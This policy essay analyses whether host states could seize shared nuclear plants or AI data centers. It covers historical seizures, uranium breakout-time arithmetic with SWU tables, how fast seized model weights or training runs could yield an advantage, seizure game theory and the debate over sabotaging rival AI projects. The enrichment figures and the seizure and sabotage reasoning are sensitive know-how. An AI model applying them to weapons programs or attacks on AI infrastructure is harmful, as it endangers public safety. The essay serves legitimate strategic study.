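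Data embassies give data centers legal protection like that of an embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017, and Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable even though no diplomats work there. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would go further by allowing foreign law to apply to some data centers in the country. Data embassies are useful protection against a host's courts and investigators, but they are no safer than ordinary embassies if the host is prepared to use force. Estonia's records are fairly safe mainly because Luxembourg has no reason to take them and Estonia holds other copies. An owner whose main asset was the computing equipment could not keep a spare copy in the same way.

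Inviolability also makes forced entry a clearer warning sign than a dispute over a license or a tax bill, because entering without permission is an unmistakable breach. The Dutch intervention at Nexperia shows how a government can avoid giving such a warning by working through a company's board and a domestic court.

### A host that expels its partners

In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked experts to study whether several states could share nuclear fuel plants. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), considers how a host state might take a shared plant for itself. The host might create a political emergency, expel the foreign staff and withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. Withdrawal would end the inspections the treaty requires and let the host run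 the plant without international control.

The group thought a shared plant was still safer than a national one if its staff came from several countries and the partners' activities were closely linked. A host that expelled its partners would anger them, risk retaliation and alert everyone else. The group hoped the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal would give other states enough time to act. It also suggested that hosts could give up their right to withdraw, accept continued inspections, or promise to return equipment and materials obtained through the partnership.

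These promises would strengthen the legal case against a host that broke them, but they would do little to stop a government that had already expelled the staff and did not intend to return the machines. The experts knew this and wrote that the scheme would fail unless other states responded with determination. They wanted the partners, the IAEA, the other members of the treaty and the UN Security Council to have responses ready. Hancock had raised the same difficulty in 1946, when he doubted that Americans would act.

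The group's better evidence came from Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which had a plant in each country. Since 1993 the partners had divided the work, with plant design mainly in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A partner could leave on a year's notice, and the group thought a new national company could then take over the plant on its soil and keep it running. The hard part would be making centrifuges for an expansion and rebuilding the research. Dividing the work limits what a host can do in later years but does little to stop it from using the capacity it already has.

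France's Eurodif plant followed another model. Several countries had a financial share in it and received enriched uranium, but France kept the technology and ran the plant. The experts considered this better for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, since the partners never learned how the machines worked. This arrangement also leaves the host with almost nothing to seize. If France had stopped deliveries, its partners could have claimed money but could not have operated the plant themselves.

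The 2005 group's advice on siting runs against geographic balancing. It linked the risk of a host breaking away to plants in countries that did not already have the technology, and it saw having fewer sites as an advantage because inspectors could watch them more closely. Both positions are reasonable, but the 2005 group was mostly concerned with one more state acquiring nuclear weapons, while the consultants of 1946 were concerned with one great power getting far ahead of the others.

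### Has a state taken over a data center?

A clear case of a host state taking over a data center in 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. The data center disputes easiest to find from those years are American ones over permits and land, and nobody took over a working site in them. This is weak evidence that no takeover happened, because a government could give an operator a secret order or change who controls the company without visibly changing the building.

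A host state that controls access to a large market may be able to get much of what it wants from a data center without seizing it, by making its demands a condition of doing business. Since 2018, for example, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province has operated Apple's iCloud service for customers in mainland China, because Chinese law requires a local operator. Apple agreed to this to keep offering the service there.

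### What limited the takers

No court or treaty got the facility back for its owner in any of the four main cases. Law affected the terms of the Suez settlement, and at Nexperia a domestic court helped take control from the owner.

Buyers and suppliers were more effective. Customers' refusal to buy its oil hurt Iran most, and the boycott lasted because other countries had oil to sell. Both halves of Nexperia suffered when they stopped supplying each other, although the Chinese half seems to have found substitutes within about a year. Russia's problem at Zaporizhzhia was mainly the war, which cut the power lines and made a restart unsafe.

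Losing foreign staff limited host states less than one might expect. It hurt Iran but did not close the refinery completely, and Egypt replaced most of the canal's pilots within weeks. But refining and piloting were old and fairly common skills, and a state might find it much harder to replace the people who run an enrichment plant or a training cluster.

Suppliers can also fail to stop a host state that has a large stock of working equipment and is willing to wear it out, as Russia did with the foreign-owned airliners it kept after 2022. Limits worked best when they covered things the state needed continually and could not get elsewhere.

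Four cases are too few for reliable statistics, and they leave out every seizure that a government considered and then dropped. Some governments may have held back because they feared lawsuits or losing an international organization's trust. The four governments here had all decided that seizure was worth the legal consequences.

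## How long a seizing state needs before the facility gives it an advantage

Geographic balancing works only if a seizing state has to wait before it gains anything useful. During that wait other states must notice the seizure, choose a response and carry it out. The condition is:

time from seizure to usable advantage > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

Detecting an open seizure should take hours, but deciding how to respond can take far longer. Britain and France invaded Egypt about three months after Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites one day after the board of the IAEA found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but Israel must have planned that operation well beforehand. A group of governments that first has to agree on what to do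 would probably take closer to three months, as at Suez.

How much time the other states need also depends on what they are trying to do. If they want to stop the seizing state, for example by bombing the plant, they have to act before it has what it wants. If they instead take over the plants on their own soil, as the consultants of 1946 expected, they stay behind by as long as they delayed. For a state that starts up an identical plant a month late, the danger depends on how much such a plant makes in a month. A faster plant is therefore worse for them in both cases, because they have less time to stop the seizing state and each day of delay puts them further behind.

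### The estimate of 1946

The consultants estimated, without giving a calculation, that a seizing state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. American wartime experience fits that estimate. The first production reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, and the United States tested its first plutonium bomb the following July. By the middle of 1946 the country probably had fewer than a dozen bombs.

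The estimate was for an arsenal. A state would have its first bomb sooner, and that might be enough if it wanted to frighten a neighbor or deter an attack on the seized plant.

The consultants were less confident about how much time knowledge would save. According to their chapter on the transition, in Atomic Archive's text, American theoretical knowledge might save a rival "a year or so" or make no significant difference. They said they could not give a reliable figure without knowing how far the rival had already got. Any estimate of warning time has the same problem, because a host that has secretly designed a bomb before the seizure has less left to do afterwards.

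### How enrichment shortened the wait

Breakout time covers only the first part of the work, making enough fissile material for one bomb. For a uranium plant, it comes from a simple division:

breakout time = separative work needed ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year

Engineers measure the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU). The amount needed depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the uranium fed into the plant, in the product, and in the depleted waste (the tails), but not on the type of machine.

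The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), puts Iran's enrichment capacity before the American strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. He takes about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent as enough for an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its core. The table is calculated from his lower figure for capacity and his figures for work and feed per kilogram.

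| Uranium fed into the plant | Work per kg of product | Work for 25 kg | Feed for 25 kg | Time at 60,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 202 SWU | 5,050 SWU | 5,800 kg | 31 days |
| Reactor fuel, 5% | 58 SWU | 1,450 SWU | about 490 kg | 9 days |
| Highly enriched, 60% | 5.3 SWU | about 130 SWU | 39 kg | 19 hours |

The same machines are about 38 times faster with the last feed than with the first. Holdren estimates that uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had 97 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent. In a seizure, the uranium already on site can therefore matter more than the size of the plant.

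A state in a hurry can also enrich faster by using more uranium, which it may not mind if it has just seized a large store. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, calculates that enriching natural uranium to 90 percent takes only about 170 SWU per kilogram of product if the operators leave 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the tails, rather than the 0.3 percent Holdren assumes.

These times are minimums. Plants rarely run at full capacity. Early in 2025, Iran had installed about 58,800 SWU of annual capacity but was enriching with only about 43,800, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington. The operators also have to adapt the plant, because commercial cascades, the groups in which centrifuges are connected, produce reactor fuel. To enrich further, they must run the product through the machines again in batches or reconnect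 the cascades. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) simulates both methods. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated that Iran would need about a week for its first 25 kg, several times longer than the result of dividing the required work by the plant's capacity.

Iran's plants were also small by commercial standards. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, more than Iran's entire capacity. An internationally owned plant supplying ten such reactors would need a capacity of about 1.5 million SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it could in theory enrich enough for one bomb in little more than a day and for about 24 bombs in a month. If the host's rivals spent a month arguing before they took over their own plants, they could start about 24 bombs behind. The consultants' year was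 long enough to allow for such a delay.

The seizing state would still need to turn the material into weapons. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, calculated that Iran's main plants could have enriched enough uranium for five weapons in about a week. That uranium would have been a gas, which technicians would have had to convert to metal, cast and machine. They would also have needed explosives and a firing circuit that worked together. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for building weapons once the material is in hand.

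The 1946 figure of a year could still hold for a host that starts with no weapon design, but it is no longer a safe assumption. Lincy and Milhollin point out that while a state enriches the uranium, it can make the other parts of a bomb in laboratories small enough to be hard to detect. A host could also do that work before the seizure. Most of the preparation would then be over by the time other states saw the clear signal that the consultants wanted, perhaps a month before the first bomb.

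### What other states can still see

Once the host has expelled the inspectors, other governments know that it is getting closer to an advantage but have trouble telling how close. Iran shows how severe this uncertainty can become. It owned its plants, so it seized nothing, but it shut the inspectors out much as a seizing state would.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the Israeli attacks began on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. The 60 percent material would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, by the agency's yardstick of about 42 kg per bomb, which is reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is boosting its enriched uranium stockpile, UN watchdog says*.

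The agency withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, in commercial satellite images. The agency asked for access, and Iran refused. In June 2026 it reported that it could not give the current size, composition or location of the stock. That had not changed by 13 November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

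After two rounds of American and Israeli bombing, the location of the uranium was still uncertain. The bombing may have made it harder to find, since Holdren notes that some of it could be under rubble. Other states facing a seizure would have to plan for the shortest plausible time to a bomb, because they could not verify how long it would likely take. They would therefore have less time to decide than an estimate based on physics alone would give them.

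### When the trained weights are already on site

The wait could be much shorter for an AI data center that is already running a frontier model when the host seizes it. The weights are in the chips' memory or in nearby storage, and the software for running them is on the machines. Reading a trillion-byte set of weights from storage at ten billion bytes a second takes under two minutes. If the host has the passwords and keys, and no hardware lock stops the chips, inference can start again the same day.

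Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard unit, has 80 billion bytes of memory, so a model of that size would need at least 13 of them. At 16 chips per copy, a site with 200,000 chips could run 12,500 copies. If each copy handled 30 tasks at once, the host would control the equivalent of 375,000 AI workers.

None of the delays that protected other states in 1946 applies here, because the model is already finished. The danger is smaller if the host's rivals have the same model and similar sites. The host then gains computing capacity and denies it to the owner, but has no better technology than its rivals. The danger is greatest when the strongest model exists at only one site.

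### When the host has to train a new model

A host that wants something better than the models its rivals have must train it, and a second division gives the minimum time:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

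Take Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists it as the first model in its data to need more than 10²⁶ operations, and estimates the total at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. On 200,000 of them at 35 percent utilization, the sum is:

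4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 6.6 million seconds

That is 76 days, or about 11 weeks. As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that training the next model, Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours, which is 51 days on 200,000 chips, even though the run was slightly larger. That implies each chip averaged about 56 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so either 35 percent is too cautious or part of the run used faster, less precise arithmetic. Epoch warns that its estimates depend on xAI's often vague public statements, so a range of seven to eleven weeks is more appropriate than a single figure.

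Britain and France took longer than that to respond at Suez. A training run could finish before a slow coalition acted, but a government with a plan ready would have more than enough time.

The time needed to train a model of a given size is also shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site in the United States, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. A host that seized a site of that size could repeat the Grok 3 run in about three weeks, but matching last year's models would not give it a lead. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a run five times the size of Grok 3's would take 100 days on the same site. A host that wants to pass the current models would therefore still need months.

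This calculation leaves out the delays that a team new to the machines would face. The team would have to learn how the owner's software worked, prepare its own data and recover from failed runs, and broken chips would slow it further. The later rounds of training would also add time. I have no good basis for estimating the total delay, but a state with few experienced AI engineers could easily need twice as long.

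A patient host could avoid much of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A host that seized the site ten weeks into an eleven-week run could continue from the latest copy and finish in a week, probably with the owner's software still installed. Atomic plants had no close equivalent, since the consultants could keep stocks small. A nearly finished model is the most valuable thing on the site, and the owner can avoid having one there only by moving the last stages of training elsewhere.

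### From a better model to a decisive advantage

A better model gives the host a decisive advantage only if the host uses it to gain a lead so large that it can impose its will on its rivals, and nobody has seen this happen with AI. AI systems already do much of the coding in AI research and can find and exploit software flaws. People disagree about how much faster this work would go if one state had a better system than everyone else.

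People who expect a fast transition mostly point to AI research. A host with hundreds of thousands of AI workers could use them to improve the AI software, which would let the same chips run more workers or more capable ones. There is evidence that large gains are possible without new hardware. Epoch estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and price competition account for some of the decline, but probably not most of it where the falls were larger.

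Whether this feeds on itself depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software twice as efficient supports twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months.

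- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the last, and the software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about ten months.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes three months, and the same gain takes two and a half years.
- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and even the fourth takes two years.

The protection that balanced sites provide also depends on *r*. Suppose a rival has an identical cluster but starts a month after the host. With *r* at 2, the host is about 1.3 times ahead after three months and about 3.3 times ahead after nine. With *r* at 0.5, the host's lead after nine months is less than 10 percent and still shrinking. These figures come from a deliberately simple model, which real research would not follow for long in either case.

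Skeptics doubt the model's first assumption, that AI does all the research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Making a year of progress in a month would require cutting the human share to about 8 percent. Experiments also limit speed, because they need the same chips that run the AI researchers, and some ideas can be judged only in a large training run. Ten 11-week runs done one after another take more than two years, however clever the researchers are. Optimists about speed reply that small experiments can stand in for large ones, which is true for some improvements, though nobody knows how many.

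Cyberattack is the other quick route, because it needs no factories. With a model much better than its rivals' at finding security flaws, the host state could attack power grids, military networks or rivals' data centers within days of the seizure. But Stuxnet, the best-documented attack on an industrial plant, took years to prepare. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. A seized cluster could supply the expert labor for such an attack in bulk, but getting into an isolated network and testing the attack beforehand would be harder to speed up. The attacked states could also use their own models to find and repair the same flaws, so this route would probably be less effective if several sides had similar models.

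Even a large lead may not make other governments obey. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. The United States and Israel had far stronger forces than Iran and bombed it heavily from the end of February 2026. The fighting wound down in April, but in November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of all its declared nuclear sites except the power plant at Bushehr, and talks on limiting its program had never properly started. A nuclear power would be harder to coerce than Iran, because its missile submarines could still strike back unless the host could find them all or cut them off from their orders. Those who think an AI lead could be decisive have to explain how it would overcome this, and having a much better model is far from a complete explanation.

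A seized site would also lose its value fairly quickly. If the largest sites keep doubling in size every seven months, a seized site that was the world's largest would be half the size of the largest seven months later, unless the host could keep buying chips. The host therefore has perhaps a year to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. That is plenty of time if *r* is well above 1 and research needs almost no human work, but probably too little if either condition fails. Measuring *r*, how much research still depends on human work, and how much large-scale experiments hold it back would do the most to narrow the disagreement. It would also help to know how vulnerable the nuclear powers' military systems are to cyberattack, but those states have strong reasons to keep that secret.

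## Whether balanced sites deter seizure or push states to seize first

A government that expects its rival to seize a plant, and knows it would have only weeks to respond, also has a reason to seize the one on its own territory first. The consultants of 1946 wanted similar plants in rival states so that no state would gain by seizing one, but this arrangement also gives every rival a plant to seize and a reason to fear the others.

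### Two hosts and four outcomes

Suppose two rival states each host one internationally owned plant of the same size. Each decides whether to keep the treaty or seize the plant on its soil, without knowing what the other has decided. A host values the four possible outcomes in arbitrary points:

- Both keep the treaty: *b*
- It seizes alone: *a*
- The other seizes alone: −*d*
- Both seize: −*c*

Assume that *b* is greater than *a*, so that a host would rather have a working treaty than a lead over its rival. Assume too that *d* is greater than *c*, because watching a rival arm is worse than arming alongside it. Each host then does best by copying the other, and its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Call the probability that the other will seize *p*. Keeping the treaty is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pd* on average, and seizing is worth (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*. Seizing is the better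 choice when:

*p* > (*b* − *a*) ÷ ((*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*))

The right-hand side is the threshold level of suspicion at which a host stops trusting the treaty. *b* − *a* is what a host loses by seizing when its rival would have kept the treaty, and *d* − *c* is the loss it avoids by seizing when its rival does too.

Let *b* be 4, *a* be 3, *d* be 10 and *c* be 6. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent, so a host that saw a 25 percent chance that its rival would seize would itself seize. Suppose that balancing works as the consultants hoped. A host that seizes alone gains little because its rival can start up its own plant, so *a* falls to 1. If only the rival seizes, the host loses less because it can start up its own plant too, so *d* falls to 7. The threshold rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent. Cutting only *a* would have raised it to 43 percent, and cutting only *d* to 50 percent.

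The points are invented, but the formula shows which changes help. If a lone seizure is worth more than the treaty (*a* above *b*), a host seizes whatever it expects its rival to do, so reassurance about the rival will not stop it. If instead being late is less harmful than joining the race (*d* below *c*), the host keeps the treaty whatever it expects.

Balancing can also undermine itself by lowering *c*, because a host with a good plant to fall back on has less to fear if both sides seize. If *c* drops from 6 to 4 in the balanced case, the threshold falls from 75 to 50 percent.

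Baruch's penalties would have had the opposite effect. A penalty of 2 points on every seizing state would raise the threshold in the unbalanced case from 20 to 60 percent. But the other powers would probably not punish a host that seized its plant only after its rival had done so. If the penalty applied only to a state that seized alone, the threshold would be 43 percent.

### Faster plants and nervous neighbors

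The gap between *d* and *c* is what a host loses by being late, and it is larger the faster the plants can produce an arsenal. If they need years, *d* is close to *c*, and a host will keep the treaty unless it is nearly certain that another host will seize the plants on its territory.

Suppose the balanced case above describes a plant where a month's delay means a loss of one point. If the plant worked four times as fast, the same delay would mean a loss of four points, and *d* would rise to 10. A faster plant would probably also give a state that seized alone a bigger lead, which could bring *a* back up to 3.

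| Case (*b* = 4, *c* = 6) | *a* | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balance | 3 | 10 | 20% |
| Balance, slow plants | 1 | 7 | 75% |
| Balance, fast plants, higher cost of delay | 1 | 10 | 43% |
| Balance, fast plants, bigger lead as well | 3 | 10 | 20% |

In the last row, the plants are spread as evenly as in the second, but the hosts are as nervous as they would be with no balance. A large modern enrichment plant is probably closer to the last row. For AI sites, the answer depends on how quickly a head start grows, which is disputed.

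Suspicion can also reinforce itself. Suppose a host thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has already decided to seize. If its threshold for seizing is 20 percent, it waits. But it may also see a 15 percent chance that the rival is merely frightened and will seize for fear of being second. The total is then 25 percent, so the host seizes, as the frightened rival feared. A passage on missile crises reproduced on the blog Isegoria describes the same spiral, in which leaders have more reason to act if they think the other side is about to find the suspense unbearable.

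A false alarm can start the spiral. Suppose reports of troops at the rival's plant arrive in 90 percent of real seizures and in 5 percent of ordinary crises without a seizure. A host that put the chance of seizure at 2 percent before the report should put it at about 27 percent afterwards. A host that seizes first when the chance exceeds 20 percent would then act, while one with a threshold of 75 percent would still have time to call and check the report.

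### States that could rearm in weeks

Since the 1960s, strategists have debated a similar problem, namely what would happen if the nuclear powers disarmed but kept the ability to rebuild their weapons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated the advantage of striking first as a central danger, and wanted arms control to reduce it even if the number of weapons did not fall. A standoff has crisis stability when neither side gains by moving first, even if both think war is likely. In the game above, a high threshold means good crisis stability.

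The American writer Jonathan Schell made the hopeful case in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that states abolish their nuclear weapons by agreement but openly keep the ability to rebuild them, so that a state that cheated would soon face rearmed rivals. He called this weaponless deterrence. In the 1990s, the American defense analyst Michael Mazarr argued for a related scheme, "virtual arsenals", in which states would keep bomb parts but no assembled bombs.

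Schell's case is strong because it makes a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who fear missiles already in flight have minutes to decide, and a mistake means nuclear war. If they fear only that a rival is rebuilding its weapons, they have days or weeks, and a mistake leaves them with an unnecessary factory, which they can shut down. Schell's proposal also removes the danger of an accidental launch. The 1946 scheme had the same appeal, and it would have begun with international ownership of the plants, which Schell's did not need.

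The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that virtual arsenals would replace a deterrent that worked with one that would fail in a crisis, when states would race to reassemble their weapons. Charles Glaser, also a political scientist (and not the Alexander Glaser who simulated the centrifuge cascades), objected that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden bombs matter little to a rival with a thousand but could matter a great deal to a rival with none.

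Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) gives the fullest version of the warning. He argued that "having the bomb" means having a schedule of how many weapons a government could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but he thought India might need a few weeks or less by 2009. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in his freezer, so he expected responsible governments to hide some bomb material and to assume that others had done the same.

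Schelling then asked what the first state to rearm would do with its few weapons. In the name of self-defense, it might use them on its enemy's laboratories and plants while it built more, demand that the enemy admit inspectors to dismantle its program, or strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. He saw one better possibility, a hurried agreement to let all sides build small deterrent forces under the inspections already in place. Otherwise he expected governments to keep plans ready to rebuild their own weapons and attack everyone else's plants, and he wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

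Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, fairly notes that much of this argument rests on the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a crisis. If a state with three bombs can't gain much from them, *a* is small and so is the urge to seize first. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, did not prevent the Berlin blockade. But a government deciding whether to seize cannot count on its rival to have concluded that a few bombs would gain it little.

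Schell and Schelling differ most over whether the first state to rearm could stop the others from following. If rebuilding depends on thousands of people and many workshops, it probably could not. But the plants proposed in 1946 would have been huge, with only a few in each country, and everyone would have known where they were. Taking over "the available facilities", as the consultants proposed, would not help other states if the seizing state had already bombed them, which it could do without an atomic bomb.

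This problem was hard to see in the consultants' scheme because a year of delay would have given the late host months to get started and to defend its plant. If the delay is a month or less, Schelling's warning fits the scheme better than Schell's hope does.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence that relies on the vulnerability of large AI sites. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They fear that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could dominate every other. They expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it gets that far, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing. If every government knows this, none should dare to make a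 bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

Under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it attacks first, to stop an AI project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' projects with or without a doctrine, because no government can trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence. A doctrine could make the attacks more predictable. States would agree on which projects are intolerable, start with mild sabotage before escalating, and let each other verify what their data centers are doing.

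Their best evidence is the physical scale of frontier training, which needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They also expect that AI systems that design their successors would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence rests on conditions AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Rivals may not see the progress at all, or may not be able to tell how dangerous a model is. The threat of attack is also hard to believe, since a state that attacked an American data center could be risking nuclear war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A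 developer can also rebuild a wrecked site or move its training elsewhere.

Mazarr, who proposed virtual arsenals, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that good security could make projects hard to sabotage quietly, leaving only the threat of missiles.

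Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. Their example is that no state has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although nobody has defined exactly what response that would bring. They are right that vague threats can deter, but the example is weaker than it looks because AI progress, unlike a blackout, often isn't visible to everyone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this complaint about the compute, chips and data centers that MAIM relies on watching.

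International ownership would remove several of these objections. A host that openly seizes a shared site crosses a line set by treaty, and everyone knows who did it. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a clearly communicated red line, a trigger and a credible threat among the requirements for deterrence. An open seizure meets the first two. Balancing helps make the threat credible, because a state's threat to take over the site on its own soil requires no attack on anyone and is much easier to believe than a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

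Two weaknesses remain. A host could take control without an open seizure, as the Dutch government did at Nexperia, and it would again be unclear whether the host had crossed the red line. A government might also build its own secret cluster, which a treaty about shared sites would not reveal.

If shared sites kept the gap between rivals' capabilities small, a rival would also have less reason to attack or seize facilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, argues that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities is what threatens China, and that no single threshold gives control to whoever crosses it first. The gap could still widen quickly after a seizure, so the outcome would again depend on warning time.

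### Fewer eggs in each basket, or more targets

MAIM and Mazarr's proposal are opposite responses to the vulnerability of AI sites. MAIM depends on the sites staying vulnerable, so that no state can safely make a bid for dominance. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might even agree to concentrate their compute for this purpose. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no attack on it would succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want an AI industry that could survive a conflict, an idea they take from the developments that stabilized the Cold War.

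In the game, a site's vulnerability can both discourage seizure and encourage it. A vulnerable site is worth less to a host that seizes it, because rivals can wreck it, so *a* falls. But the seizing state can also wreck its rival's vulnerable site first, so *d* rises. In the balanced case with fast plants, the threshold was 20 percent. If rivals could quickly destroy a seized site, *a* would fall from 3 to 0 and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If the seizing state could also destroy its rival's site on the first day, *d* would rise from 10 to 18 and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. Vulnerability mostly helps keep the peace when seizing a site and preparing an attack from it takes longer than noticing the seizure and responding.

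Spreading sites helps most when each can work alone. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of disabling any given site, whether it is the only one or one of ten. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, the chance of disabling all ten would be about one in ten million. But balanced sites would probably use the same chips and software, so a single flaw could shut them all down.

If the ten sites must work together on one training run, spreading them out makes the run more likely to fail. Unless the others could carry on without it, the loss of any one site would stop the run, which would happen 89 percent of the time. Schelling saw the same problem in proposals to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles. He praised the United States for spreading out its Minuteman missiles so that no single weapon could destroy more than one, but he called it a "perverse" kind of dispersal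 when an enemy could disable a missile by hitting the missile, the warhead or the road between them. A training run spread across several countries would have many such weak points, including the cables. A host could also stop the run without seizing anything, by cutting off its own site.

Schelling also noted that inspecting a warhead store gives away its location. Shared data centers would have the same problem, because their owner would have to tell every member state where they were. They could be spread out but not hidden, and hiding is half of what Mazarr recommends.

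More sites would also mean more false alarms. The uranium bank's agreement lets Kazakh officials enter without consent in an emergency, and any data center treaty would need a similar rule for fires. Such an entry could look like the start of a seizure, as could a power cut, a severed cable or a military exercise nearby. If each site independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, at least one would occur in about 10 percent of years with two sites and 40 percent with ten.

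But extra sites also make an alarm easier to interpret. A host planning a seizure would want to take all its sites at once, because seizing one would warn the owner to disable the rest. With five sites in one country, trouble at one is probably an accident, but trouble at all five within an hour probably isn't. The owner would have to give each site its own power supply and network connections, or a regional blackout would look like a seizure. Several independent sites in each country are therefore safer than one large site, though they cost more to build and guard and would be less useful for the largest training runs.

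### Promises, hostages and restraint

Balancing raises the threshold, but another approach is to lower *p* by convincing each host that the other does not intend to move. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, then build confidence through openness and joint work on shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. He admits that the promises alone would not do much because the two governments trust each other so little.

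In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study why such promises are weak. They imagine that the United States is about to gain an AI advantage large enough to threaten its rivals' survival. A rival must choose between going to war now and trusting the United States to hold back. In their model, the rival attacks if it thinks the probability of domination is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it puts that probability above 20 percent.

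The leader would like to prove that it will hold back, but an aggressive leader would send the same reassuring signals. Spending money on reassurance doesn't prove good intent, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A promise works only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination, and the damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's leaders change, and may change their minds once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible or that the leader would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to keep the rivals' fear below the level that would start a war, perhaps only until they catch up.

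A host would be least able to give such reassurance just after seizing a shared site, because it would have broken its most important promise. Any restraint would therefore have to be in place before the seizure.

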